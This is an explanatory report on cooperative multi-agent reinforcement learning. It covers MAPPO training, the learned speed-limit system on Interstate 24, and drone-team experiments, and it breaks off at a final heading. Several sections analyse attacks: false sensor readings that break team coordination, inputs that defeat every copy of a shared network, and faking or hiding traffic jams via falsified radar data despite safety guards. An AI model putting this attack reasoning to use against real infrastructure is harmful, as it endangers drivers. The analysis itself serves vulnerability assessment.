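# Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning in drone swarms, social robots, energy dispatch and embodied robots: where it is deployed and how it can be attacked

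## What is cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how does a trained team get from simulator to machine?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (cooperative MARL) trains several controllers to work as a team. In reinforcement learning, a decision-maker, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. An agent can be a drone, a solar inverter, a warehouse robot or an electronic road sign. Its policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. In the cooperative multi-agent version, several agents learn side by side and all receive the same reward, so an agent gains nothing by doing well at its teammates' expense.

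Agents in such a team usually have only partial observation of their environment. A drone's camera covers the ground beneath it and perhaps one or two neighbours, and the drone must choose its next move from that view without knowing what the others are choosing at the same moment.

Papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning often list drone swarms, social robots, energy dispatch and other robots as its uses. Jin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making Applications*, describe cooperative decision-making techniques as widely applicable in autonomous driving, drone navigation and disaster rescue. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, considered only work that had succeeded at least to some degree on physical robots. They found that real-world examples of robots learning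 to interact with one another were much rarer than examples of robots learning to walk or navigate. Both findings can be true, because a method can suit a task before anyone has used it for that task. But to assess the damage an attack on a learned team could do, we need to know which teams exist outside a simulator.

### The problem in mathematical form

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it as a tuple:

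$$\langle \mathbb{I}, \mathbb{S}, \{\mathbb{A}_i\}, T, \{\mathbb{O}_i\}, O, R, \mathcal{H}, \gamma \rangle$$

A small example makes the symbols easier to follow. A team has two drones, A and B, and there are two sites, one in the west and one in the east. The team receives a reward of 1 for each site that has a drone over it.

- $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents: A and B.
- $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $b_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. Here there are two: A starts to the west of B, or to the east.
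- $\mathbb{A}_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$: fly to the west site or fly to the east site. A joint action $\mathbf{a}$ lists one action for each agent.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $\mathbb{O}_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive: "partner is to my east" or "partner is to my west".
- $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to. Here the sensors are perfect.
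- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the shared reward: 2 if the drones choose different sites, 1 if they choose the same one.
- $\mathcal{H}$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the task ends.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

A solution is a joint policy $\pi$: one local policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ for each agent, giving the probability of action $a_i$ after the history $h_i$ of what that agent alone has observed and done. The team's objective is the expected discounted sum of shared rewards,

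$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

where $t$ counts the steps, $s_t$ and $\mathbf{a}_t$ are the state and joint action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything random: starting states, sensor readings, the agents' own choices.

Amato gives the worst-case complexity of finding the best joint policy as essentially doubly exponential. With two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, for example, a single drone can face 1,023 different histories, so it has $2^{1023}$ possible deterministic policies, a number with 308 digits. That is too many to search, so training improves a policy gradually, and it can settle on one that no small change would improve but that is still not the best.

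### One false observation

If each drone tosses a coin to choose a site, they land on different sites half the time and average a reward of 1.5. If training has instead produced a convention, such as "take the site on your own side", the western drone goes west, the eastern drone goes east, and the reward is 2 every time.

Suppose an attacker falsifies one of B's sensor readings. B is in the east, but the false reading places A further east. B applies the rule correctly and flies to the west site, where A is also heading. The reward drops to 1, which is worse than the coin toss. This is a coordination failure, a loss that arises because the agents' actions do not fit together, even though each action looks reasonable alone. An engineer who replayed B's log would see that B followed its policy for that reading.

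If an attacker falsifies both readings, the drones swap sites and again earn a reward of 2. The mismatch between team members is therefore what hurts the team, and one wrong reading can do more damage than two. A forged position signal, a false message or a hijacked teammate can each create such a mismatch.

The loss also depends on how long the false readings last. If the team faces the same choice at every step forever and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the undisturbed team collects $2/(1-0.9) = 20$. One false reading at the first step cuts that to 19, and a false reading at every step cuts it to 10.

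### Central training, local execution

Most cooperative teams learn their conventions through centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes as the dominant paradigm. The trainer may use information about the whole team, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. The trainer can get this information because training usually happens in a simulator, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, and a program can read every variable there.

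A widely used CTDE algorithm is MAPPO, short for multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, which Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested on four sets of cooperative games. It trains two neural networks. The actor is the policy. The critic is a value estimate, a prediction of how much reward the team will still collect. Training repeats this loop:

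1. The simulator runs a batch of episodes. At each step every agent's actor takes in that agent's observation and outputs a probability for each action, and the program draws an action from those probabilities.
2. The trainer records the observations, the actions, the shared reward $r_t$ and the state of the whole team.
3. The critic takes the whole-team information and predicts the reward to come. The difference between what happened and what the critic predicted is the advantage, roughly $A_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$, where $V_t$ is the critic's prediction at step $t$.
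4. The trainer adjusts the actor so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so.
5. The trainer moves the critic's predictions towards the rewards that the team in fact collected.

Step 4 has a brake on it, and the brake is the "proximal" part of the name. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The trainer maximises

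$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an action that had a probability of 0.50 earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.55. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping $\epsilon$ below 0.2, and suggest that small steps help because each agent is learning against teammates who are changing as well.

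In the two-drone case, the critic starts by predicting 1.5. When the drones land on different sites, the advantage is +0.5 and both choices become more probable. When they land on the same site, it is −0.5 and both become less probable. The reward favours neither "take your own side" nor "cross over", so chance determines which rule the drones learn. A second training run could produce the opposite rule, in which case a drone from the first run and a drone from the second would fly to the same site even without an attacker.

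The critic is used only during training. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a standard benchmark of simulated battles, the critic's input includes the health and shield status of every unit on the map, including enemies, and the weapon state of every team member. During play, each unit uses the trained actor and its own observation, which is limited to its sight radius.

*Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment* (Fan, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to simulated drones that learn to hover as radio relays over moving ground stations. During training, the critic received the position and velocity of every drone and the position of every station. After training, each drone had only its own position and velocity, the stations within sensing range, and a message of 64 numbers from each neighbour whose radio link was good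 enough. When communication was limited, the system covered about 12% more stations than plain MAPPO, though it was tested only in simulation. A decentralised team can therefore still depend at run time on what its members transmit.

Central critics are popular, but *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) compared them with local critics in theory and in experiments and found that neither is strictly better. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the benefit of a central critic also varied by task. MAPPO and a version with purely local critics performed similarly on most SMAC maps. In the card game Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards, the two scored almost the same with two players (23.89 for MAPPO and 24.00 for the local version), but with five players MAPPO averaged 23.04 and the local version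 20.75.

A critic that takes in only the true state has a subtler defect, which Amato illustrates with a well-known puzzle. Two agents stand before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. They can open a door or listen, which gives a noisy clue. Because the critic already has the tiger's position as input, it assigns no value to listening, so the agents learn to open a door without listening first. A critic that also takes in the agents' histories avoids this error. The puzzle suggests that a team trained with a state-only critic would be poor at double-checking a suspicious reading, though this is an inference, not the result of testing an attack.

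### One network in every machine

Teams of identical agents commonly share parameters, which means every agent runs a copy of the same network. Yu and colleagues did this for both actor and critic in every benchmark with identical agents. This helps because each agent's experience trains the one network, so a team of ten produces ten times the data per episode. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) warns that sharing makes identical agents behave identically, which is a drawback where the coordination is complex, and suggests adding an identifying number to each agent's observation. However, the copies behave identically only when their inputs are identical. The two drones could share the rule "take your own side" and still go different ways because their readings differ.

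If the shared network responds badly to some input, every machine that carries it does too, so an attacker who finds that input on one captured drone can use it against the whole fleet. Spare machines running the same network do not provide redundancy, because the same input defeats them too. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem, with no attacker involved, on Interstate 24 in Tennessee, where one policy runs 67 speed-limit controllers and does not fit the few stretches with a lower legal maximum.

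*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), a study of single agents playing Atari games, suggests that separate networks would only partly solve this problem. A small image disturbance computed against a policy for one game cut the performance of a separately trained policy for another game by 54.6%, and of a policy for a third game by 65.9%, although both of those policies had undergone training meant to resist such disturbances. The study is five years old and did not test teams, but it gives reason to doubt that separate training alone gives each agent separate weaknesses.

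### From simulator to machine

Running a simulator-trained policy on physical machines is called sim-to-real transfer. In its simplest form, "zero-shot" transfer, engineers copy the trained network onto the machine and it runs there with no further learning. Tang and colleagues found that the more mature uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have often used zero-shot transfer, especially in walking and navigation, where the physics is relatively stable and easy to simulate.

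Moving a policy from simulator to machine is difficult because real conditions differ from simulated ones. Real motors lag, sensors drift and floors are slippery. Engineers narrow the gap by building measurements of the real motors into the simulator, or by adding noise to the simulated sensors. They also randomise the simulator's settings so that the policy learns to handle many slightly different conditions and is more likely to cope with real ones. *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (2021) cites a robot hand from OpenAI that learned to solve a Rubik's Cube from simulated practice alone. A team faces sources of error that a single hand does not, such as lost messages and teammates that respond late. If the simulator leaves these out, the team may learn a convention that works only when messages arrive and teammates respond on time.

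Learning directly on the machines would remove the gap, but it is rare. Tang and colleagues explain that trial and error on real hardware is slow and often unsafe, and that a person or some mechanism has to reset the robot after each failure. They add that the complexity of the interactions grows exponentially with the number of robots.

Engineers usually freeze a policy after training. To keep learning, an agent must try actions that may be worse than its current best, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so over a crowd or on a power line. The central critic also needs team-wide information that may not be available in the field. And if one agent changes its part of a convention while the others keep theirs, two drones can again end up over one site. Freezing the policy also keeps test results valid, because they apply only to the version tested. On Interstate 24, each new software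 version first runs on live traffic data for about a month without controlling the signs.

An attacker can't corrupt a frozen policy by feeding it bad experience after deployment, because it no longer learns. But the policy repeats its mistakes until somebody installs a new version, so an attacker with a copy can practice attacks on it before trying them on the real machines.

### What is not a learned team

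Many machines look like learned teams but coordinate in other ways. In a scripted swarm, for example, programmers write the rules or flight paths in advance. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists fixed priority orders among the established ways for agents to avoid conflicts. A fixed order would solve the two-drone problem by always giving A the west site. A human can read and check such a rule more easily than a network's weights.

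A central optimiser collects all the data and calculates every agent's action. Fan and colleagues used one as a benchmark for their drones. It had full information about the ground stations and gave an approximate upper bound on coverage, but it was too slow for live control. Where the computer is fast enough and the links are dependable, as in much of the electricity system, central calculation is a serious alternative to a learned team, which may then offer no improvement.

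Single-agent reinforcement learning trains one controller by itself. Copying that controller to twenty robots gives them all the same skill, but they have not learned to coordinate. According to Tang and colleagues, in much of the work on robot football, researchers train one player and transfer its policy to the others.

Teams of language-model agents consist of general-purpose models that plan and exchange instructions in ordinary language, whereas a MAPPO actor maps sensor values to actions without using language. Jin and colleagues note that designers often combine language models with reinforcement learning, so some systems will fall into both categories.

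What counts as evidence depends on these distinctions. A forged satellite signal can mislead a drone whatever software it runs, so a real case involving a scripted drone is also evidence about learned ones. An input computed against a particular neural network endangers only machines that run a network it works on. Reports of "AI swarms" rarely specify which kind of machine they describe.

### Four levels of use

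Tang and colleagues sort robot learning into six levels: simulation only, limited lab conditions, diverse lab conditions, confined real-world conditions, diverse real-world conditions, and deployment on commercial products. Four levels are enough for learned teams because so few cases fall at the upper end.

| Level of use | What the evidence must show | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The trained policies control a team inside a simulator | A proposal without results |
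| Laboratory hardware | Physical machines run the learned policies in a space the researchers control | A simulator fed with recorded real data |
| Field trial | The machines run the policies where the job would really take place, for a limited period under the researchers' supervision | An outdoor demonstration flown by a script or a pilot |
| Regular operation | An operator relies on the policies day to day, with a known site, start date and number of machines | A product announcement, or a sale without a record of use |

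The top level deliberately differs from Tang and colleagues' scale, because a road authority's control system can be in daily service without being a commercial product, and a product can be on sale with its learned features switched off. At every level, the evidence must also show that the policies were learned and that they were trained for a team.

Placing a system on this scale takes some judgement. Tang and colleagues caution that many papers describe just one real-world trial, and that they themselves had to rely on the authors' own accounts. One successful flight in a hall and a hundred flights in changing light both count as laboratory hardware, though the second is far better evidence. The Interstate 24 system reaches regular operation, but its designers gave each controller its own reward, so it only loosely meets the definition of a cooperative team.

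## Which learned team has the best record in public service?

The best-documented learned team in public service is probably the one that sets speed limits on Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, Tennessee. Electronic signs on 67 gantries lower the limit when traffic ahead slows down. On 8 March 2024, a policy trained with MAPPO began choosing those limits, updating every sign every 30 seconds, day and night. It had made more than 38.5 million decisions by that November (Work, 2024, *Resilient traffic systems*). The limits are legally enforceable, and about 160,000 vehicles use the road each day.

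Traffic control is a good standard for judging the four uses that papers usually list, although it isn't one of them. The road deployment has a named operator, a start date, a known number of machines and a published comparison with the previous software.

The New Jersey Turnpike had variable speed limits in the 1960s, long before learned controllers, and most systems follow fixed rules. When the Tennessee Department of Transportation switched on the Interstate 24 signs in June 2023, they also used a rule-based program, which posted limits close to the slowest speed measured nearby. The learned team replaced a system that already worked, so it is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from learning.

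### What each sign observes and learns

Each gantry is one agent, and none receives data from the whole corridor. On every cycle, an agent receives five numbers: the speed and occupancy of traffic at its own radar sensor, the same two readings from the next gantry upstream, and the limit just chosen by the next gantry downstream (further along in the direction of travel). Occupancy is the share of time that a vehicle is in the sensor's detection zone. The agent then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The gantry furthest downstream picks first and the choices pass back up the road, so a sign half a mile before a jam can adjust its limit to suit the one at the jam.

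Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, describe the training method. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{adapt}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{safe}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{mob}}$$

- $r_{\text{adapt}}$ is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything other than 30. Otherwise it is 0.
- $r_{\text{safe}}$ rewards a gradual slowdown. It is positive when, for example, a sign shows 50 and the next one downstream shows 40. If the drop to the next sign is more than 10 mph, the agent loses 2 points for every 10 mph of it.
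- $r_{\text{mob}} = (e^{v/70}-1)/(e-1)$, where $v$ is the measured speed, capped at 70 mph. It rises from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 70 mph.

Suppose traffic is moving at 30 mph, the next sign downstream shows 30, and this sign shows 60. The agent loses 2 points for ignoring the jam and 1.8 for the 30 mph drop between the signs, and gains 0.16 for mobility, for a total of about −3.6. It would have scored +0.16 if its sign had shown 30.

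The agents have separate rewards, linked by a safety term that makes each agent's score depend on its neighbour's choice. An earlier version of the method also included team-wide reward terms, but the designers got better results with local terms alone.

The team trained on a simulated seven-mile, four-lane stretch of the westbound road, with eight agents at half-mile intervals upstream of a busy on-ramp. Traffic entered at 1,850 vehicles per lane in the first simulated hour, enough to cause a jam, and at half that rate in the second, so that the jam could clear. The designers expected low compliance on the real road, so they had only 5% of the simulated drivers obey the signs. One training run took about 12.5 hours on one desktop computer.

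All the agents shared one network, so extending the system to a longer road only meant running more copies. In the MARVEL paper, Zhang and colleagues tested the policy on a simulated 17-mile road with 34 gantries, in three traffic scenarios with ten runs each. In the scenario with 5% compliance, it cut their measure of speed variation from 0.43 without signs to 0.18, about the same as the rule-based program's 0.17. Both methods made the longest queue longer than it was with no speed control, by about 29% under the learned policy and 50% under the rule-based program. A version with local critics failed to show 30 mph in congested traffic about 55 times per run, compared with 19 times for MAPPO, which has a central critic.

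The designers then ran the policy on all 67 controllers, in both directions, without further learning. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared sensor readings from the road with readings from the simulator. The real and simulated readings differed more from each other than real readings differed from day to day or simulated readings from run to run. The policy still worked, although fixed rules were there to correct it.

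### The mask and the guards

A penalty in the reward discourages a bad action but does not prevent it. US standards for road signs allow the limit to drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next in a slowdown, and in simulation the trained policy occasionally broke that rule. On the road, a filter removes the illegal options before the policy chooses a limit, a technique known as invalid action masking. If a sign shows 40, the policy can choose only 30, 40 or 50 for the sign before it. The filter does not restrict increases, so the limit can jump back to 70 after a jam.

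Three safety guards, which are fixed rules outside the learned policy, then correct the result:

- **Speed matching** deals with extreme choices that do not fit the traffic. If the policy picks 30, the guard rounds the measured speed up to the next multiple of 10 and posts that instead, within the range of 30 to 70 and never more than 10 mph above the next sign downstream. If the policy picks 70 while occupancy is high, the guard again posts the rounded-up speed. It leaves choices of 40, 50 and 60 alone.
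- **The maximum-limit guard** caps each sign at the legal maximum for its stretch of road, which in a few places is 65 or 55 mph.
- **The debounce guard** removes a single high limit between two lower ones, such as 30, 60, 50 in the direction of travel. In the 2025 description of the system, the middle sign drops to the higher of its neighbours, here 50. In the 2024 description it drops to the lower, here 30.

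SmartWay CS, the traffic centre's own management software, checks the limits once more before posting them.

Zhang and colleagues report that the learned policy decides up to 98% of the time, based on 34 million decisions over six months. This figure excludes gantries where the legal maximum is below 70. At the other gantries, the sign showed the policy's choice unaltered in 98.4% of westbound cases and 97.6% of eastbound ones. Across all 67 gantries, the shares were 81.3% and 87.4%, mainly because the policy kept choosing 70 where the law allows less.

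The guards also intervened more often in rush hour, when the signs matter most. Even excluding the low-limit gantries, the policy's share fell to 93.0% westbound and 86.5% eastbound. These percentages count a masked choice as the policy's own, so they don't show how often the mask removed the network's preferred option. They also don't measure how often the posted limit was right.

### Is the road safer, and is learning the reason?

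The best evidence for the learned policy comes from two direct comparisons with the rule-based program. The first used a section of the road where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. Zhang and colleagues used data from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 to trace virtual cars through the recorded traffic. Whenever a car slowed below 30 mph between two signs, they checked whether the sign it had just passed showed 30. The sign showed 30 in 88.6% of cases under the learned policy and 74.4% under the rule-based program.

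That is the reported 14% improvement, which is actually 14 percentage points, and it cut missed warnings by more than half. False warnings stayed about level, at 1.6% and 1.7%. However, the test covered only seven signs, all westbound, and the rule-based program ran in the background on traffic that the learned policy was already influencing. The policy's success rate also depended on the data used to judge it, and would have been 98.0% on the coarser radar data that the policy receives.

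The second comparison measured response time. The researchers marked 546 unusual jams by hand in sensor records from January to June 2024, many caused by crashes. The learned policy reacted in less than a minute on average and the rule-based program in 2.15 minutes, which the researchers report as a 75% reduction. Staff at the traffic centre took more than nine minutes to log such events. The learned policy only ran in the background until 8 March, so part of this record predates its control of the signs.

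The crash figures are for variable speed limits in general, not the learned policy specifically. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after, and the learned policy controlled the signs for only about the last 15 weeks of the second year. They call the results preliminary. Where and when the signs were showing a reduced limit (or would have been, in the earlier year), crashes fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. When the signs were inactive, crashes rose by 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5 a month.

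The 26% reduction in the paper's abstract appears to be the sum of those two percentages. If the 12% rise is what would have happened anyway, the reduction is closer to 24%. Total crashes hardly changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, though traffic grew by 6.6%. Secondary crashes, which happen in the disruption after an earlier crash, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month.

Two later evaluations covered the same road. *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025) was written for the state, and *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025) is a University of Tennessee study.

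| Evaluation | Periods compared | Change in crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One year before and one year after June 2023 | Down 14% with signs active, up 12% with signs inactive; secondary crashes down 50% |
| Castro and Barbour | January 2021 to June 2023, and June 2023 to December 2024 | Primary crashes down 7%, rear-end crashes down 10% |
| Gu and Han | Before and after the speed-limit and lane-control signs | Rear-end crashes down 14.0%, secondary crashes down 13.8% |

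The signs probably prevent crashes, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the learned policy. Castro and Barbour acknowledge that it is hard to tell which part of the project caused a given change. A Belgian study cited by Zhang and colleagues (2024) found 18% fewer injury crashes after variable speed limits were introduced, so a fall of this size does not require a learned controller. The halving of secondary crashes also looks doubtful compared with Gu and Han's figure of 13.8%.

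Evaluators also disagree about the effect on traffic flow. Gu and Han found that rush-hour congestion started 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer once the signs were running, probably because of cautious settings. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor Reduced Overall* (2026), a summary of their study, reports that average westbound travel time rose from 26 to 32.5 minutes. (It also reports that all crashes fell by 18.1%, but in the study that figure is for suspected serious-injury crashes.) Castro and Barbour report almost no change in travel time.

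The two evaluations also differ widely on the return on investment. Gu and Han estimate a return of $1.13 per dollar over ten years, whereas Castro and Barbour's benefit-cost ratio is 4.98. Different assumptions about service life and discount rate explain part of the gap. Because estimates of the working system's value differ so much, any estimate of what its failure would cost will be rough.

### Is it still running in 2026?

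In 2025 Zhang and colleagues described the learned system as still operating, and Castro and Barbour reported full-time use of the software at the traffic centre. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) still presented it as a deployed system, although the data in that document end in December 2024. In August the department's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) advised other road authorities to get sensors and data working before they build a model. The system is therefore probably still in service, but only newer operating data could confirm that the same policy sets the speed limits.

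It is also unclear whether the policy still learns. Castro and Barbour write that the system now learns from real traffic, but the research papers describe a policy trained in simulation, and the MARVEL paper lists training on recorded road data as a possible next step. If the policy retrains on road data, false experience could corrupt it, a risk that a frozen policy avoids.

### What an attacker could do to the signs

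The signs depend on 60 roadside radar units, about 0.3 miles apart. Each unit reports average speeds every 30 seconds, and the system smooths the readings over 90 seconds. A program at the traffic centre, the AI-DSS (artificial intelligence decision support system), fills in missing values and runs the policy for every gantry. It then sends the limits to SmartWay CS over the kind of TCP/IP connection described in *System architecture for AI-enabled corridor management*, a thesis on the software. Since one program computes all the decisions, messages between the agents never travel by radio. An attacker would have to break into the program to forge them, and could then do much more.

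False radar readings are a more direct way to mislead the policy itself. The analysis below is inferred from the published design, not from an actual attack.

Faking a jam looks easier than hiding one. According to the MARVEL paper, when several sensors serve one gantry, the program uses the reading that most suggests congestion, which is the lowest speed if occupancy is similar at all of them and the highest occupancy otherwise. One false slow reading could therefore make a sign show 30 on a clear road. The mask would then hold the next three signs upstream to at most 40, 50 and 60, spreading the error across four signs and about a mile and a half. Drivers would at least slow down in steps. The likely harm is delay, plus some risk of rear-end crashes if a few drivers brake for the sign and most do not.

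To hide a real jam, an attacker would have to falsify every sensor that would reveal it. The mask also limits what the attacker can do. If the queue reaches back past the next sign downstream and that sign correctly shows 30, the sign receiving false data can show no more than 40. The danger is a short new queue between two signs, just after a crash. The next sign downstream may then correctly show 70, so the sign receiving false data can show 70 too, and drivers approaching the queue get no warning. They would be no worse informed than on a road without such signs, unless they had come to rely on them. Some traffic-centre staff treat an unexpected drop in the limits as evidence of a crash, so hiding a jam could also delay help.

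The guards limit what the policy can post, but they rely on the same sensors as the policy. If the policy picks 30 mph, speed matching raises the limit when the radar correctly reports traffic at 65 mph, but leaves it in place when the radar falsely reports 20 mph. Even with correct readings, speed matching lets through a mistaken 40 or 50 mph on a clear road. The guards do keep every sign between 30 mph and the legal maximum for its stretch, but an intruder who controlled SmartWay CS or the signs themselves would bypass them.

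Zhang and colleagues have published the deployed algorithm and data from a typical morning rush hour, which is enough for anyone to reproduce the policy's decisions. An attacker could use this to prepare a white-box attack, which uses the network's own parameters, but independent researchers could also use it to find weaknesses first. The two deployment papers and the MARVEL paper report no security test, and the federal summaries mention none. The road authority may have run tests without publishing them.

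### Other learned controllers in transport

Another large experiment took place on the same interstate in November 2022, when researchers put learned controllers on 100 vehicles to smooth out stop-and-go waves. A computer in each vehicle adjusted its cruise control to the traffic. Published work describes it as the largest open-road test of its kind. It was a field trial, and the cars were probably not a learned team, since the paper's title describes the method as scaling up single-agent algorithms.

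Traffic signals seem a natural use for cooperative MARL, with one agent at each junction. On the road parallel to Interstate 24, the AI-DSS can recommend new signal timings to an operator, but it does not run a learned agent at every junction. Gu and Han found 20% to 30% fewer crashes in three cities after signal upgrades. Those signals are in regular operation, but the results are evidence about better signal systems rather than a learned team.

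Ride-hailing is harder to classify. Companies such as DiDi have used reinforcement learning in regular live dispatch, but typically as one component of a central optimiser. The learned component estimates the value of having a driver in a given place at a given time, and the optimiser uses those estimates to match drivers with passengers. The drivers' phones do not run policies of their own.

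## Do drone swarms fly on learned team policies, and what would a failure of coordination cost?

Real drones have flown on learned team policies, but nearly always indoors and a few at a time. Small groups have carried a load, chased another drone and raced through gates using policies learned in simulation. One research group has also flown a swarm on a learned policy outdoors, in woodland without satellite positioning, which probably counts as a field trial. None of the flights described below was part of regular operation.

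### Three drones carrying one load

The clearest case of cooperative MARL on physical drones comes from *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Matoses Gimenez et al., 2025). Three 0.6 kg quadrotors held a 1.4 kg basket on one-metre cables and had to move it to a given point and tilt it to a given angle. If one drone pulls too hard, the basket swings and drags the other two with it.

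The team trained for 17 hours in a simulator, using MAPPO with one shared network and one shared reward. The reward depended mainly on the position and angle of the load, with smaller terms for smooth and economical flight. After training, each drone received its own state, an ID number, the load's position and angle, and the target. It had no data about the other drones and exchanged no messages with them, so it could infer what they were doing only from how the load moved.

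Each drone ran the network on board, 100 times a second. The network produced a desired acceleration and rotation rate, and a conventional controller converted these into rotor speeds. However, the drones relied on an external motion-capture system for the load's position. Cameras around the room tracked markers on the drones and the load.

Zeng and colleagues compared the learned team with a central optimiser. On a two-metre move, the learned team took 8.36 seconds to settle near the target and the optimiser took 6.84. Their final position errors were similar, at 4 cm and 5 cm respectively. The learned policy needed 6 milliseconds per decision, while the optimiser needed 78, rising to 267 with six drones. The optimiser was far better at following a moving target, with an average error of 10 cm on a figure-eight path against 82 cm for the learned team, which had not trained for that task.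 These tracking errors don't measure how often a flight would fail.

In the tests most relevant to an attack, one of the three drones misbehaved or failed. The researchers replaced one drone's policy with an ordinary controller and ordered that drone to pull the load 0.7 m outwards, then push it 0.3 m inwards. The other two drones largely compensated. In another flight, they switched one drone off, and it hung from the load as dead weight. The remaining two could still move and turn the load, but they lost control of its tilt around one axis.

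A comparison policy that received the states of all three drones did worse in both tests. With the misbehaving drone, its average position error was 0.42 m, compared with 0.28 m for the policy without teammate data. After the shutdown, it oscillated so badly that the dead drone repeatedly hit the ground, and when it then received new targets, its error reached 1.50 m, compared with 0.67 m for the other policy. This is likely because a dead teammate's state was unlike anything in the training data, and the policy without teammate data never received that state.

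So extra information about teammates can make a team more fragile. The test does not show that the team resists attack, because the misbehaving drone followed a few simple commands and nobody had optimised its behaviour to bring the load down.

### Chasing and racing

The pursuit test in *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) is weaker evidence. Two small quadrotors chased a third around two obstacles. The policy came from a simulated game in which a team of pursuers and a team of evaders learned against each other using MAPPO. The researchers measured the drones' starting positions by hand, and the drones then tracked their own positions with onboard motion sensors.

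Wang and colleagues disabled one pursuer at step 30 of 100. The other kept chasing the evader but switched from blocking its path to following it directly. However, the disabled drone stayed in place and still obstructed the evader, whereas a drone that lost power would fall. The pursuers and the evader also flew at different heights, and a drone paused whenever another came too close, so the test provides little evidence about whether the policy can prevent a collision. They show three trials and give no capture rate.

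The best evidence on how drones with learned policies behave close together at speed comes from racing, although racing is a competitive task. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026), up to four 220-gram drones raced around a 75-metre indoor circuit at up to 22 metres per second. Each drone had its own reward, with one point for every metre of progress towards the next gate, a little more for its place in the race, and a penalty for flying too close to another drone.

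Each drone's own reward favoured avoiding the others. In a four-drone race, moving from last place to first adds 0.0075 points per step, while flying at 20 metres per second within 15 cm of an opponent subtracts about 0.036 points per step, nearly five times as much. A mid-air collision subtracts at least one point and normally ends the simulated race for both drones.

When two or three autonomous drones raced each other, every drone finished every race. When four raced, they completed 90.87% of the course on average, based on 12 individual results that appear to come from three races. In four races against a five-time Swiss champion, three autonomous drones completed 91.67% of the course on average, compared with his 58.33%. Two of the autonomous drones collided in one of those races.

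The headline claim of 50% fewer collisions comes from simulation. In simulated races with one to eight drones, the average crash rate fell from 77.99% for policies trained alone to 23.30% for the final method. That is a relative reduction of about 70%, although the figures include crashes into gates and walls.

Four simulated drones that trained together learned to avoid each other almost perfectly by each keeping to a different racing line. When Geles and colleagues then raced each policy against copies of itself, average completion dropped to about 60%. This is the same problem as the two drones that learned opposite conventions in separate training runs. A cooperative swarm could face it too, whenever an operator replaces a lost drone with one running a different software version.

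They addressed this by varying the opponents during training. The learning drone faced earlier versions of itself 75% of the time and otherwise faced policies from a pool of 20 others, four of which ignored the other drones. The resulting policy completed about 90% of the course against three copies of itself, but only 56% with eight drones in the air, twice the number used in training. Training with varied partners might also help a cooperative team cope with a faulty member, though the races did not test sabotage.

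### The Sapience contest winner

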